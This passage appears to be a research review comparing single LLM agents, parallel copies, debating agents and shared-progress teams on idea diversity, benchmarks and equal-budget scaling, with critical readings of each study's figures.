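A single copy has access to what it has already written, but parallel copies don't have access to each other's work unless someone passes it on. In *Single-Agent Generation Surpasses Multi-Agent Systems in Semantic Diversity*, Cui, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how much this affects the variety of ideas. With GPT-5's help, they wrote 300 questions, such as what would happen if humans never needed sleep. For each question, a model first listed several perspectives, such as ethics or politics. Then either one copy answered from all the perspectives in a single reply,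 or separate copies answered from one perspective each.

The table shows the average Vendi score of 16 answers from GPT-4.1-mini, for different ways of dividing the work.

| Copies | Answers from each | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 6.67 |
| 2 | 8 | 6.39 |
| 4 | 4 | 6.01 |
| 8 | 2 | 5.35 |
| 16 | 1 | 4.20 |

The single copy scored higher even though each of the 16 separate copies had its own perspective. At typical prices, the 16 copies also cost about 8.5 times as much, because each one has to read the instructions again. When the separate copies could read one another's first answers before writing a second set, their score rose to 5.10, but the single copy's second set scored 7.54. Two other models showed the same pattern.

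Cui and colleagues hypothesize that lists in human writing rarely repeat a point, so a model asked for a list has learned to make the items differ. They also checked whether the extra variety came from careless answers. GPT-4o flagged logical errors in only 74 of about 210,000 answers, and 81 per cent of the flagged answers came from separate copies. The check covered errors such as contradictions, so it does not show which answers were better.

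This is strong evidence against using 16 copies to produce 16 ideas. It is much weaker evidence about a million, because one copy can't list a million good ideas in one reply. The 2024 experiment with research ideas gave the model the titles of its earlier ideas, yet 95 per cent of the ideas it produced were duplicates. Showing a model its earlier ideas helps most while the list is short. A large run should probably use many copies that each write a short list, since splitting 16 answers between two copies lowered the Vendi score by only 4 per cent.

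### Teams that talk

Letting copies discuss their ideas has mixed effects on variety. Chen and colleagues had teams of agents, mostly copies of DeepSeek-V3, discuss a research topic and agree on one written proposal. They ran each arrangement 50 times on each of 20 topics and measured the variety among the resulting proposals, more than 10,000 in all.

Going from three agents to seven lowered the Vendi score per agent from 1.03 to 0.47, which implies that the score itself rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Larger teams were therefore not a useful source of variety. The fall per agent is less serious than it sounds, because a team writes one proposal whatever its size, and there is no obvious reason why doubling the team should double the variety across 50 discussions.

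How a team worked together made a larger difference. Teams of agents playing junior researchers, with nobody in charge, scored 8.08, while teams playing experts from different fields scored 4.65. Seniority alone doesn't explain the gap, because when the agents talked as equals, those playing senior researchers produced more varied proposals than those playing juniors. Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to expertise combined with hierarchy, which leads agents to settle on a safe proposal. Two methods long used against the same problem in human meetings also helped. Agents that first wrote down ideas alone began the discussion with the most variety, and teams split into subgroups kept disagreeing for longer.

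### Personas and different models

Users can also give each copy a different persona, or mix copies of several models. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), Yang, Qu and colleagues tested agents on seven question sets covering mathematics, logic, medicine and common sense. The agents used three small models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights. The table shows the results when the agents voted on the answer.

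| Agents | Number needed to match 16 identical agents | Highest accuracy at any number |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 16 | 65.5% |
| One model, different personas | 8 | 66.0% |
| Different models, no personas | 4 | 71.5% |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 76.9% |

Two agents that differed in both model and persona scored 67.7 per cent, slightly above the 65.3 per cent of 16 identical ones. People quote this result, but only the first two rows concern copies of a single model. In those rows, personas halved the number of agents needed and raised the highest accuracy by half a percentage point. Most of the gain came from mixing models, which isn't possible with copies of one model.

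The comparison also slightly favors the mixed teams, because the figures for identical agents are averages over the three models, and a mixed team could gain partly by including a model that was better than average at a given subject. Yang and colleagues caution that larger models may behave differently. The result supports mixing models when agents vote, but because the questions had known answers, it is only indirect evidence about new ideas.

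Schaeffer and colleagues provide more direct evidence that prompts matter for open-ended requests. They found that changing the prompt reliably made responses more varied, as measured by embeddings. Changing the prompt would probably help a small run most. If the model can produce many rare ideas besides the common one, a large run will produce some of them anyway, but better prompts may produce them with fewer copies.

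Changing only the random sampling seems to do less. Jiang and colleagues tried a method called min-p, which allows a high temperature while discarding very unlikely tokens, and 61 per cent of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Services are hard to compare on this point because not all providers apply the temperature that a user requests (*The One-Word Census*, 2026).

### Does more variety make the best idea better?

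In the formula for the best of many scores, a wider spread in quality raises the best score a great deal when there are many copies. Embeddings measure spread in meaning instead, and ideas can differ widely in meaning while all being mediocre.

On a set of school science questions, Yang and colleagues found that personas raised the effective number of different answers (by the same formula as the Vendi score) from 1.20 to 1.35, but raised voting accuracy by only 0.2 points. Mixing models raised the effective number less, to 1.25, but raised accuracy by 2.5 points. Personas seem to have changed how the agents wrote more than which questions they got right.

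The best evidence that variety can improve the best result comes from programming, where tests identify the correct programs. In *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024) first tested how much a program's success depends on the plan behind it. They had GPT-4o-mini write five plans for each of 75 problems, then 25 programs from each plan. Usually, either nearly all the programs from a plan worked or nearly all failed, so running more copies on a bad plan rarely helps.

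Their method, PlanSearch, makes the plans differ before the model writes any code:

- The model lists several observations about the problem, usually three to six.
- The software forms every combination of up to two observations, and the model derives further observations from each.
- The model turns each resulting combination into a plan, then writes a second plan on the assumption that the first is wrong.
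- It turns each plan into an outline and then into a program.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 55.6 per cent of a set of recent contest problems with 200 ordinary attempts per problem, and 77 per cent with 200 attempts from PlanSearch. GPT-4o solved 60.6 per cent with ordinary attempts and 73 per cent with PlanSearch. Across models and methods, the more the ideas behind a model's programs differed, the more the model gained from making 200 attempts instead of one.

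PlanSearch often lowered the success rate of a single attempt, because it spreads the attempts over more plans, many of them bad. That is worthwhile with 200 attempts and a test suite to check them, but not for a user who will read only the first answer. PlanSearch also uses more computing per program, though Wang and colleagues found that it still did better on equal computing once the budget was large enough.

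The gain from PlanSearch may be smaller for current models. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 90.8 per cent of the problems with 200 ordinary attempts and 91.3 per cent with PlanSearch. It had little room left to improve, so harder problems would make a fairer test.

None of these studies measured whether the best research idea improved as variety grew. Chen and colleagues report average quality, which was slightly lower for the more varied junior teams (7.88 out of 10) than for the interdisciplinary teams (8.50). As a rough calculation, if the Vendi scores of 8.08 for the junior teams and 4.65 for the interdisciplinary teams were numbers of independent ideas, the junior teams' best idea would be about 0.3 standard deviations further above their average than the interdisciplinary teams' best idea was above theirs. That would make up for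 the lower average only if the standard deviation of quality were at least two points, which is a lot on a ten-point scale. However, the quality scores came from DeepSeek-V3, which was judging proposals written by its own copies.

A small pool can still contain good ideas. Si and colleagues had 79 researchers rate ideas from the model's pools and ideas from 49 experts, without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the model's ideas almost a point higher for novelty on a ten-point scale. The experts probably didn't submit their best ideas, since on average they placed them in the top 43 per cent of their own past ideas. When the model ranked its pool, its top choices had no clear advantage over the experts' ideas in overall score. Ideas that one of the researchers chose by hand from the same pool scored 0.66 points higher than the experts' ideas, a statistically significant difference.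 The reviewers saw only written ideas, and Kong and colleagues note that generated ideas can look promising and then prove weaker once someone implements them.

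## Experiments in which copies share their progress

Copies may gain more from sharing results than from sharing ideas. When one copy has tested something and measured the result, the others can start from it. In theory, copies that share results can do far better than the same number working independently, provided the task has several stages and the copies can check each one. In 2026, several groups tested this with real agents.

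### Identical agents with a shared log

Park and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, ran the most direct test. The agents in their teams all run the same model with the same tools and instructions, and have no assigned roles or manager. Each agent has its own context and scratch folder. They communicate through a shared folder with a log of findings, a record of scores and a file of evidence against ideas that looked good.

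At the start, each agent claims a numbered slot, reads the approaches the others have declared, and declares a different one. While it works, it posts short notes about its findings, with evidence that others can check. An agent should keep its own approach unless another clearly beats it on a measured and reproduced result, its own is blocked, or the run is about to end. If it adopts another agent's approach, it should still keep one real difference, such as a parameter or a fallback. After three attempts without improvement, it should switch to a fundamentally different approach that no other active agent is using.

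Most of these rules are meant to prevent herding. Software enforces the slots, but the other rules are only instructions in a prompt.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small grid games without instructions, so a player has to work out the controls, rules and goal by playing. Each game has six to ten levels. Park and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play the 25 public games, with 64 solo attempts at each game and 20 attempts by teams of each size. On every level, an agent could make up to five times as many moves as a first-time human player needed. Each agent played its own copy of the game. If one agent cleared a level, it could tell the others how, but they still had to make the moves themselves.

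Teams of three solved a game 4.6 per cent of the time on average, compared with 1.4 per cent for the best of three independent agents. Teams of five did so 8.0 per cent of the time, compared with 2.2 per cent for the best of five independent agents. Matching a team of three would take 13 independent agents, and matching a team of five would take 33.

The whole gain in solved games came from four of the 25 games.

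| Game | Successes in 64 solo attempts | Five independent agents | Team of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT09 | 6 | 40% | 100% |
| LP85 | 0 | 0% | 65% |
| AR25 | 1 | 8% | 20% |
| SB26 | 1 | 8% | 15% |

The figure of 33 averages over large differences between tasks. Going by the solo results, 33 independent agents would solve each of AR25 and SB26 about half the time, far more often than the team, but would never solve LP85. Without LP85, about 17 independent agents would match the team. This estimate is also rough, because the solo success rates for AR25 and SB26 are each based on a single success.

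The game LP85 is the best evidence in these experiments that a team can do something its members cannot do alone. Solo agents failed 64 times in a row, so their success rate is unlikely to be above 4.6 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). At that rate, at least one of five independent agents would succeed about 21 per cent of the time, so luck does not explain the team's 65 per cent. But about 22 independent agents with that success rate could match the team, so the results do not rule out that independent copies could solve the game without sharing progress.

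Park and colleagues also gave a single agent five times the usual number of moves, as many as a whole team had. On LP85 its success rate never rose above 10 per cent, and on SB26 it never finished the game. In theory, a single agent that progressed at a constant rate would have done as well as the team, but it probably gets stuck in its own line of thought.

The team's advantage disappeared when moves were scarce. In another test, the five members shared one agent's allowance, which left each with about as many moves as a human beginner needs. The team then got no further than the first level of LP85 and the third level of SB26. It did worse than a single agent with the same total because no member had the minimum number of moves needed to explore an unfamiliar game.

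For the same number of moves, teams also wrote nearly twice as many tokens as an equal number of independent agents. Independent agents were ahead for about the first 400,000 tokens per agent. With larger budgets, the team needed fewer tokens to achieve the same result. Matching a team of five would take 33 independent agents, which would write 4.9 times as many tokens as the team.

Working in a team also improved individual agents' results. On the benchmark's official score, which rewards clearing levels in few moves, a solo agent averaged 3.8 per cent, while the average member of a team of five got 8.9 per cent, about the same as the best of five independent agents. The average furthest level reached also rose in 18 of the 25 games and fell in the other seven, by at most 0.85 of a level.

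Sonnet 4.6 is weak at these games, so it had plenty of room to improve. Adding four teammates brought the solve rate to only 8 per cent, while Park and colleagues note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily on the benchmark. A better model therefore helped far more than a team did.

### Packing shapes and shrinking a program

The second task was to write a program that packs polyominoes, shapes made of squares like the pieces in Tetris, into as small a rectangle as possible. A scoring program ran each submission on 70 hidden sets of pieces and returned the average share of the rectangle that the pieces filled. Agents could submit as often as they liked.

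| Model and time limit | Best solo run | Best team run |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, 3 hours | 0.883 (60 runs) | 0.945 (20 teams of three) |
| Sonnet 4.6, 72 hours | 0.891 (12 runs) | 0.910 (2 teams of four) |
| Opus 4.6, 72 hours | 0.893 (12 runs) | 0.922 (2 teams of four) |

The best previously published score was 0.894. The team's 0.945 is more fairly compared with the solo agents' 0.883, because the 60 solo agents and the 20 teams of three had the same model and the same total of 180 agent-hours. Park and colleagues' summary instead compares it with a solo score of 0.893, from a run that used a different model and had up to 72 hours.

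These results come from the best runs, so they do not show how well a typical team did. Luck clearly mattered, since the best three-hour team beat both of the 72-hour Sonnet teams. Park and colleagues attribute this to the small number of long runs. Still, the best team won all three comparisons, even though the solo runs had at least as many agent-hours as the teams.

In the best run, the agents depended on each other. The first agent began by placing pieces in rows, then along the upper edge of the pieces already in the box. The second looked for the lowest free position for each piece. Both methods stalled near 0.80 because they left enclosed gaps that later pieces could not fill.

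The first agent identified the problem and proposed placing each piece where it would touch the most occupied squares. Its program for this was slow, and the score barely changed for half an hour. The second agent read the proposal in the log and wrote its own version without looking at the first agent's code. That version, with further work on its speed, raised the score to nearly 0.87. The second agent then found a way to try every orientation of a piece within the limit of two seconds per set, which raised the score past 0.90. A third agent counted the walls of the box as occupied squares so that pieces would fit snugly into corners, and further refinements raised the score to 0.945.

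The strongest solo agent also tried counting contacts, and other teams considered searching all orientations, but none of them made these ideas work as well within the time limits. The winning team had one agent with a good idea and another that could make it fast. Because the agents were identical copies, their different roles came only from what each had been doing before.

The third task was to build the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection with at least 99.4 per cent accuracy. The size included both the code and the weights after compression. Four GPT-5.6 Sol agents working as a team for 96 hours got down to 1,957 bytes. The best of four independent agents with the same time reached 3,160 bytes. The best human-designed program took up 2,461 bytes, but Park and colleagues produced that version themselves by retraining and compressing an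 open-source model, rather than taking it from a contest in which many people had tried to save every byte.

Here too, the team was behind for about the first hour. Then one agent found a design that used the same small set of filters nine times, and within ten minutes the other three had adopted it. The agents then improved different parts of the design, so sharing it did not lead to herding. Late in the run, one agent had a version of 1,993 bytes when the team's best was 1,970. It combined the new part of its version with another agent's final layer and got 1,959 bytes. The other agent saved the last two bytes by reordering. An independent agent with a losing version would have had nothing to combine it with. There was only one team run, so it is unclear how often a team would do this well.

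### Other teams that build on measured results

The earlier packing record came from a similar system, which Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *CORAL*. Its agents are also identical and have no fixed roles. They share a folder of scored attempts, notes and reusable tools, and the software regularly reminds them to write up what they have learned. An agent that has gone five attempts without improving gets a prompt to try something fundamentally different.

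Qu and colleagues gave agents a task that Anthropic had set as a test for job applicants, which was to make a program run in as few processor cycles as possible. The best known result had been 1,363 cycles. One Claude Opus 4.6 agent reached 1,350 and a team of four reached 1,103. This difference alone is weak evidence that sharing helped, because the team made 596 scored attempts and the single agent made 56. Qu and colleagues also compared the team with the best of four independent runs, which is a much fairer test, and report that the team won on all three tasks they tried.

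Attempts that started from another agent's program made up 36 per cent of the team's attempts but produced 66 per cent of its new records. This fits the idea that agents benefit from each other's progress. The figures may overstate the effect, because agents presumably copy a teammate's program when it is the best available, and starting from the best program makes a record more likely whoever wrote it.

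A single copy can get part of the benefit of sharing by saving notes and tools for its own later use. When Qu and colleagues stopped a single agent from writing them, its result worsened from 1,350 cycles to 1,601. A fair comparison for a team is therefore a single agent that keeps good notes.

*Evolving Agent Teams* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents at equal cost. Its system is more complex than the other two because a supervisor agent watches the team and changes the agents' roles whenever progress stalls. The supervisor might assign one agent to a single stubborn bug, or ask another to challenge a claim that no further progress is possible. All the teams' notes and programs stay in a shared folder, so each new team starts with what earlier ones learned.

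The main tasks were to write fast programs for graphics processors. On one of them, a single agent tried a design that used the processor's fastest instructions, repeatedly failed to get correct results, and switched to an easier design. Its program ran at about half the speed of one written by experts. With the same token budget, the changing team got the harder design to work, and its program ran at about three-quarters of the speed of the experts' program.

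Later tests with newer models gave mixed results. On one task, where each side had $300 to spend, the team's program was 2.13 times as fast as an existing production program and the single agent's was 1.65 times as fast. On another, both sides started from a program that an earlier team had greatly improved. After spending $200 each, the team had made it 5.6 per cent faster and the single agent 4.7 per cent, close to a tie. The single agent needed all of its 20 hours to spend that much. In the same 20 hours the team spent $509 and reached 8.3 per cent, so much of its advantage came from being able to spend more before the deadline.

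These comparisons rest on one or two runs each, and they do not isolate the effect of the number of copies. In one account of a long run, the supervisor gave the work to a single agent, along with the notes from all the agents, and that agent made the program 32 per cent faster. Some of the apparent benefit of teamwork may come from a fresh start with good notes.

### Teams that only talk

Earlier experiments with communicating copies were much less encouraging. Most used debate, in which several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and reasons, and answer again. *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) compared several kinds of debate with simpler methods on seven sets of questions, mainly using GPT-3.5. Debate did not reliably beat a majority vote among independent answers. According to *iMAD* (2025), most debate systems also use three to five times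 as many tokens as a single agent, and a debate sometimes replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

One of the debate methods has an agent called the devil that is supposed to disagree with the other agent. This method did worst overall on medical questions, often ending with a less accurate answer than it began with. Smit and colleagues then told the devil to agree 90 per cent of the time, and the method went from worst to best on a set of medical exam questions. On arithmetic puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, more disagreement worked better. So the best amount of agreement depended on how often the first answer was correct, which the agents had no way to check.

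Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, measured how easily models give up a correct answer. They gave 11 models 3,299 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after six other agents had given scripted answers. When all six gave the same wrong answer, GPT-4o abandoned 24 per cent of the answers it had got right alone. When the six had been right in earlier rounds and then gave a wrong answer, it abandoned 38 per cent.

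Distrust also led to errors. When the six had been wrong in earlier rounds and then gave the right answer, GPT-4o abandoned 27 per cent of its own correct answers. Nobody told the models which answers were right. Larger models generally resisted better. The models tested were all from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better still.

A team may fail to use the knowledge of its expert member. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four language models rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon, and compared the rankings with one by NASA's experts. Only one member of each team had the experts' reasons for their ranking. In some teams, all four members were copies of the same model, differing only in this information. On average, the team's error was 79 per cent larger than the informed member's error alone. Telling the team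 who the expert was did not help, and larger teams did worse.

The transcripts suggest that the agents' habit of compromising was the reason. In one, the expert explained that a portable heater was of little use because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the Moon, in spacesuits that controlled their temperature. Another agent replied by proposing a compromise that moved the heater up the list anyway. Teams that compromised more had larger errors. The same habit also protected teams from sabotage, so one member instructed to push the worst possible ranking did little harm.

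Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of different models on standard questions, and report that the teams fell 6 to 41 per cent short of a hypothetical chooser that always picks a right answer if any member has one. The teams look much better when compared with the best single model. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Test | Best single model | Team | Team told who is strongest on each question | Perfect chooser |
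|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79.0 |

Each test had only 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be luck. On four of the five tests, then, the teams did about as well as their best member, but on mathematics the team did clearly worse. Even matching the best member is a poor result for the compute used by four models talking for four rounds.

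### Does checkable progress explain the difference?

Park and colleagues think the two sets of results differ because agents in their tasks could check whether a teammate's result was better before building on it, whereas agents in debates could only judge how convincing a teammate sounded.

Weng and colleagues found that when the six scripted agents gave the right answer, the model Qwen2-72B switched to it on 56 per cent of the questions it had got wrong alone. When they gave a wrong answer, it abandoned 29 per cent of its own correct answers. A checker that let agents adopt only real improvements would keep the corrections and prevent most of the new mistakes.

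The harm also grows with the length of the task. Suppose agents judge a teammate's result correctly nine times in ten and never notice a mistake afterwards. The chance that ten successive handovers are all sound is then 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. Such errors may be tolerable on short questions, but work that continues for days needs more reliable checking.

Park and colleagues tested their explanation on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 practical tasks on a computer's command line. The official tests run only after an agent has finished, and the checks available during the work are often incomplete. One task asks for a working mailing list, but the check that agents can run covers only subscribing, not sending announcements or unsubscribing. A single Sonnet 4.6 agent completed 52.5 per cent of the tasks. When two agents worked independently, at least one succeeded on 62.4 per cent, while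 teams of two succeeded on 60.7 per cent.

This is weaker support for the explanation than it seems, because the independent agents' 62.4 per cent is only about one and a half tasks above the team's 60.7 per cent. The comparison also favours the independent agents, because it counts a task as solved if either of them solved it, while the team had to hand in a single result. A user who couldn't tell which of the two independent results was right, and chose at random, would get a correct one 52.5 per cent of the time. For that user, the team's 60.7 per cent is an improvement, even though the agents could check only part of their work.

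The debate experiments also mostly used older models that answered short questions without tools, whereas the successful teams used models from 2026 that could run programs and work for hours. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 debate studies, found that in most of them every agent reads every other agent's full answer, and then a vote decides the result. It also found that researchers chose this design by convention, not because they had compared it with others.

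Another explanation is the agents' incentives. Chen, Niu and colleagues argue in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) that agents who try to win a debate mislead each other, while agents who try to agree drop useful objections too soon. Agents who tried to give each other accurate information did better than both at tasks such as finding errors. This is consistent with the results of Park and colleagues, who also tell their agents to post evidence and look for flaws in the leading idea, so their teams' success could come partly from good instructions.

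A checker is also not enough by itself. Cao and colleagues tried a team of four agents with fixed roles on one of the graphics-processor tasks. Tests showed that the team's program gave wrong results, but the team took much longer than a single agent to fix it. One member knew how the processor needed the data to be arranged, and another had written code that arranged it differently. They exchanged messages and agreed on the numbers, but neither compared the requirement with the code. A single agent with both in its context would probably have seen the mismatch.

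*Local Work, Global Progress* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) reports a similar result for agents planning routes for robots. Three agents each controlled some of the robots, and a program checked every proposed change before adding it to the shared plan. When the agents were also told which of their robots were colliding with other agents' robots, they found a plan without collisions in every run. Without that information they rarely did. The program still blocked harmful changes, but an agent whose proposal was rejected learned only that it was bad, not what to try instead.

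The clearest test of this explanation would be to run the same agents on the same task with and without access to the scores, but none of these experiments did that. For now, checkable progress is a plausible reason for much of the difference, along with larger budgets, better models and messages that contain what the next agent needs.

Agents can also add to the checks they are given. In one of Cao and colleagues' runs, the agents discovered that the official tests missed a certain kind of bug, so they wrote a stricter test that every later version of the program had to pass.

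## Experiments on team size and equal budgets

The teams that did well by sharing progress had three to five members. A larger team can try more things at once, but its members have more messages to read. The same money could instead pay for separate attempts, a longer run or a better model. In 2026 several groups compared these options, using up to 1,024 agents.

### A hundred agents in three arrangements

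Wang and colleagues made the most direct comparison. On each of their 12 tasks, they ran about 100 independent copies of Qwen3.8-27B and ten teams of ten copies. On four of the tasks, they also ran single teams of up to 100 copies. Each team had a forum where any member could post and read notes, but no roles and no manager. Only a team's best submission counted.

Adding independent agents soon stopped helping much. Fifty agents achieved 81 to 100 per cent of the gain achieved by 100. Ten teams of ten beat 100 independent agents on ten of the 12 tasks and scored 27 per cent higher on average. The table shows five of the tasks.

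| Task | Best of 10 agents | One team of ten | Best of 100 agents | Best of ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | 12.2 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Classifying nodes of a graph | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Locating groundwater pollution | 79.9 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
| Placing advertisements | 74.5 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| Fast code for running a language model | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |

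The average of 27 per cent comes largely from formal mathematics, where the teams scored nearly three times as high as the independent agents. Without that task, the average is about 12 per cent. Team members also used up to 2.2 times as many tokens as independent agents, so with equal token budgets the independent group could have been up to about twice as large. A group that size probably wouldn't have closed the larger gaps, since the second 50 agents added so little.

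Ten teams of ten agents scored 8 to 30 per cent higher than a single team of 100 on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried both. On two of those tasks, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents that never communicated. Scores also fell on all four tasks when the team grew from 64 agents to 100. On the graph task, two teams of 50 both got the maximum score of 100, while the teams of 100 averaged less than 90.

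Wang and colleagues think large teams converge on one solution. Their agents agreed with a named teammate more than three times as often as they disagreed. In one run with nine agents on the groundwater task, an agent found a new best answer, six of its eight teammates resubmitted it within ten minutes, and eight of the nine agents finished with the same score. Copying this fast helps a small team because no agent wastes time on an inferior solution, but it can leave every agent in a team of 100 refining the same idea.

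There is little evidence on the largest teams. Wang and colleagues ran two teams of 64 and two of 100 on each task, and got only one usable score for a team of 100 at writing code for a graphics processor. If going from 64 members to 100 made no difference, the scores would still fall on all four tasks by chance one time in 16. The forum may also have contributed to the decline. In teams of 64 and 100, its index listed only unread posts and the newest 100, so agents could easily lose track of older findings. A better forum might make a team of 100 more useful.

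### Why ten teams of ten did best

The formula for the best of many scores, which adds a gain from selection to the average score, explains most of this. On the graph task, a team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, and the expected maximum of ten draws is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The formula's predictions, including the earlier one for single agents, are

best of 100 agents: 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 = 81.7

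best of ten teams: 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 = 92.1

Choosing among ten teams instead of 100 agents reduces the gain from selection by about 16 points, but working in teams raises the average by 27 points. The teams' measured score was 95.1, a little higher than predicted. A single team of 100 produces only one result, so it gains nothing from selection and can only win if its average is higher than the best of ten smaller teams.

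Teams of ten averaged higher than single agents on all 12 tasks, by 0.5 to 4.4 of the agents' standard deviations. If teams and agents had equal spread, a lead of 0.97 standard deviations would be enough to justify teams of ten on a budget of 100 agents, and 0.73 on a budget of 1,000. On nine of the 12 tasks, the formula correctly predicted whether teams or independent agents would win.

Teams helped less when Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight tasks with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Teams did better than independent agents at every budget on three tasks, though on one of these their lead shrank from 11 per cent with ten agents to 2 per cent with 100. The two groups tied on three other tasks. Independent agents led by about a point in formal mathematics, where teams had helped the weaker model by far the most. They also led on a task about attacking a web browser,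 until both groups reached the maximum score.

### Larger teams on work that can be divided

A much larger team kept improving at a different kind of work. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song et al., 2026) tested teams on the five hardest tasks in ProgramBench, which gives agents a working program and its documentation but not its source code. The agents must write a new program that behaves the same way, and hidden tests compare the two. Each agent was a copy of GPT-5.6 Sol with the same instructions, no manager and six hours to work.

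Each agent reads what the others have done, announces a piece of work, does it, checks it and merges it into the shared program, then starts again. The average share of tests passed rose from 19.3 per cent with one agent to 20.7 with eight, 26.5 with 32 and 28.8 with 128. On one of the programs, the document converter pandoc, Zhan and colleagues also tested 1,024 agents, which passed 55.1 per cent of the tests, compared with 50.9 for 128 agents and 33.9 for one.

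These results probably differ from the decline that Wang and colleagues saw because the tasks were different. A document converter handles many formats, so one agent can work on tables while another works on footnotes, and both improve the converter. When 100 agents all try to improve one short piece of code, most of what they produce is an alternative to the best version, not an addition to it.

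Zhan and colleagues gave teams of different sizes the same amount of time, not the same budget. The 128 agents used 128 times as many agent-hours as one agent and raised the average score by about half. A single agent would need 256 days to work as many hours as 1,024 agents work in six hours. The results show that a large team can do much more by a deadline, but not that it is a better use of the money.

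Other studies found that larger teams soon stopped improving:

- *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) reports no significant difference in quality between self-organising teams of 64 and 256 copies of GPT-4.1-mini. About 45 per cent of the agents in the largest team chose to do nothing. The teams of 64 already scored 0.964, apparently out of 1, so the tasks were probably too easy to benefit from more agents.
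- MacNet, a system that connects agents in a fixed network, improved along a logistic curve as its developers added agents, according to Wang and colleagues. Such a curve rises slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off.
- *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Yubin Kim and colleagues, found that coordination helped a great deal on some tasks and did serious harm on others, again according to Wang and colleagues. A later version of the study has the title *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, which fits the smaller gains with DeepSeek.

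Anthropic also published results for teams of its own models in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document that describes the model's tests. Understanding AI reported that most of the improvement came from going from one agent to ten. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had longer. This suggests that going from 30 agents to 100 mostly saved time.

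### The same budget for one copy

Wang and colleagues compared one agent working for 12 hours on the graph task with two agents working for six hours each. Single agents averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after 12. The better of two independent six-hour agents averaged 57.6, and a team of two averaged 57.4. Two copies therefore did clearly better than one for the same 12 agent-hours, whether or not they communicated.

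This is one of the few tests of whether many copies beat one copy that runs longer, but it covers only one task and two copies. The six-hour scores also came from agents that expected to have 12 hours, and an agent with a shorter deadline might have worked faster. The result fits the experiment by Park and colleagues in which a single agent got stuck on a game even when it had as many moves as a whole team.

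Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 compares single agents with small teams on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. A team of five with a combined limit of 5 million tokens answered 85.4 per cent correctly, and a single agent with a limit of 10 million answered 84.3 per cent. The team's lead amounts to about 14 questions and could be luck, but it needed only a fifth of the time. (Anthropic calculated the times from token counts at fixed speeds, plus the time that tools took to run.)

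The speed-up was largest on hard questions. Five agents were no faster than one on questions that earlier Claude models always got right, but they were typically about three times as fast on questions that those models got wrong more than half the time. On ProgramBench, a team of three reached a score of 0.6 about 1.8 times as fast as a single agent, but their final scores were nearly the same. In both tests, teams used more tokens than a single agent to reach the same score.

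Assigning roles to copies of a small model brought no clear benefit either. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) used one model with 7 billion weights as a planner that set goals, an executor that chose actions, and a critic that suggested corrections when progress stalled. A program repeatedly rewrote the role instructions and kept changes that helped. It did the same for a single agent's instructions. Both setups used the same total number of model calls.

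The team completed 103 of 134 household tasks in a text-based game and the single agent completed 101, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When Dylan and colleagues tested the finished instructions, the team also made 1.8 times as many model calls per task. The program had left the instructions for the planner and critic empty because no version it tried had helped. On a shopping test, the team scored 0.185 and the single agent 0.245, a difference that could also be due to chance.

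With only 134 tasks, the test was too small to detect a moderate benefit. The results are consistent with anything from an advantage of about seven percentage points for the team to a disadvantage of about four. The roles also took turns on a single attempt, so the experiment is evidence against this division of labour but provides little evidence about many copies searching in parallel.

### Many weak copies or one strong model

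Users can also spend the money on a better model. Wang and colleagues compared Qwen3.8-27B with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger and more expensive model, at equal cost. They ran Qwen on their own processors and calculated each agent's cost as a flat share of the processors' hourly cost, about $18 for 12 hours on most tasks. For each GPT-5.6 Sol agent, they counted the price of the tokens it used.

| Task | Five GPT-5.6 Sol agents | Qwen teams of ten at the same price | Best Qwen team |
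|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | 47.9 | 8 | 52.0 |
| Mapping rock density from gravity | 19.7 | 4 | 29.0 |
| Classifying nodes of a graph | 84.6 | 3 | 86.9 |

The Qwen teams won on these three tasks and one other, and GPT-5.6 Sol won on the remaining four. If Wang and colleagues had priced Qwen by its tokens as well, the Qwen teams would have won or tied on six of the eight. Many weaker copies can therefore replace a few runs of a stronger model on some tasks, at least when a program can pick the best result.

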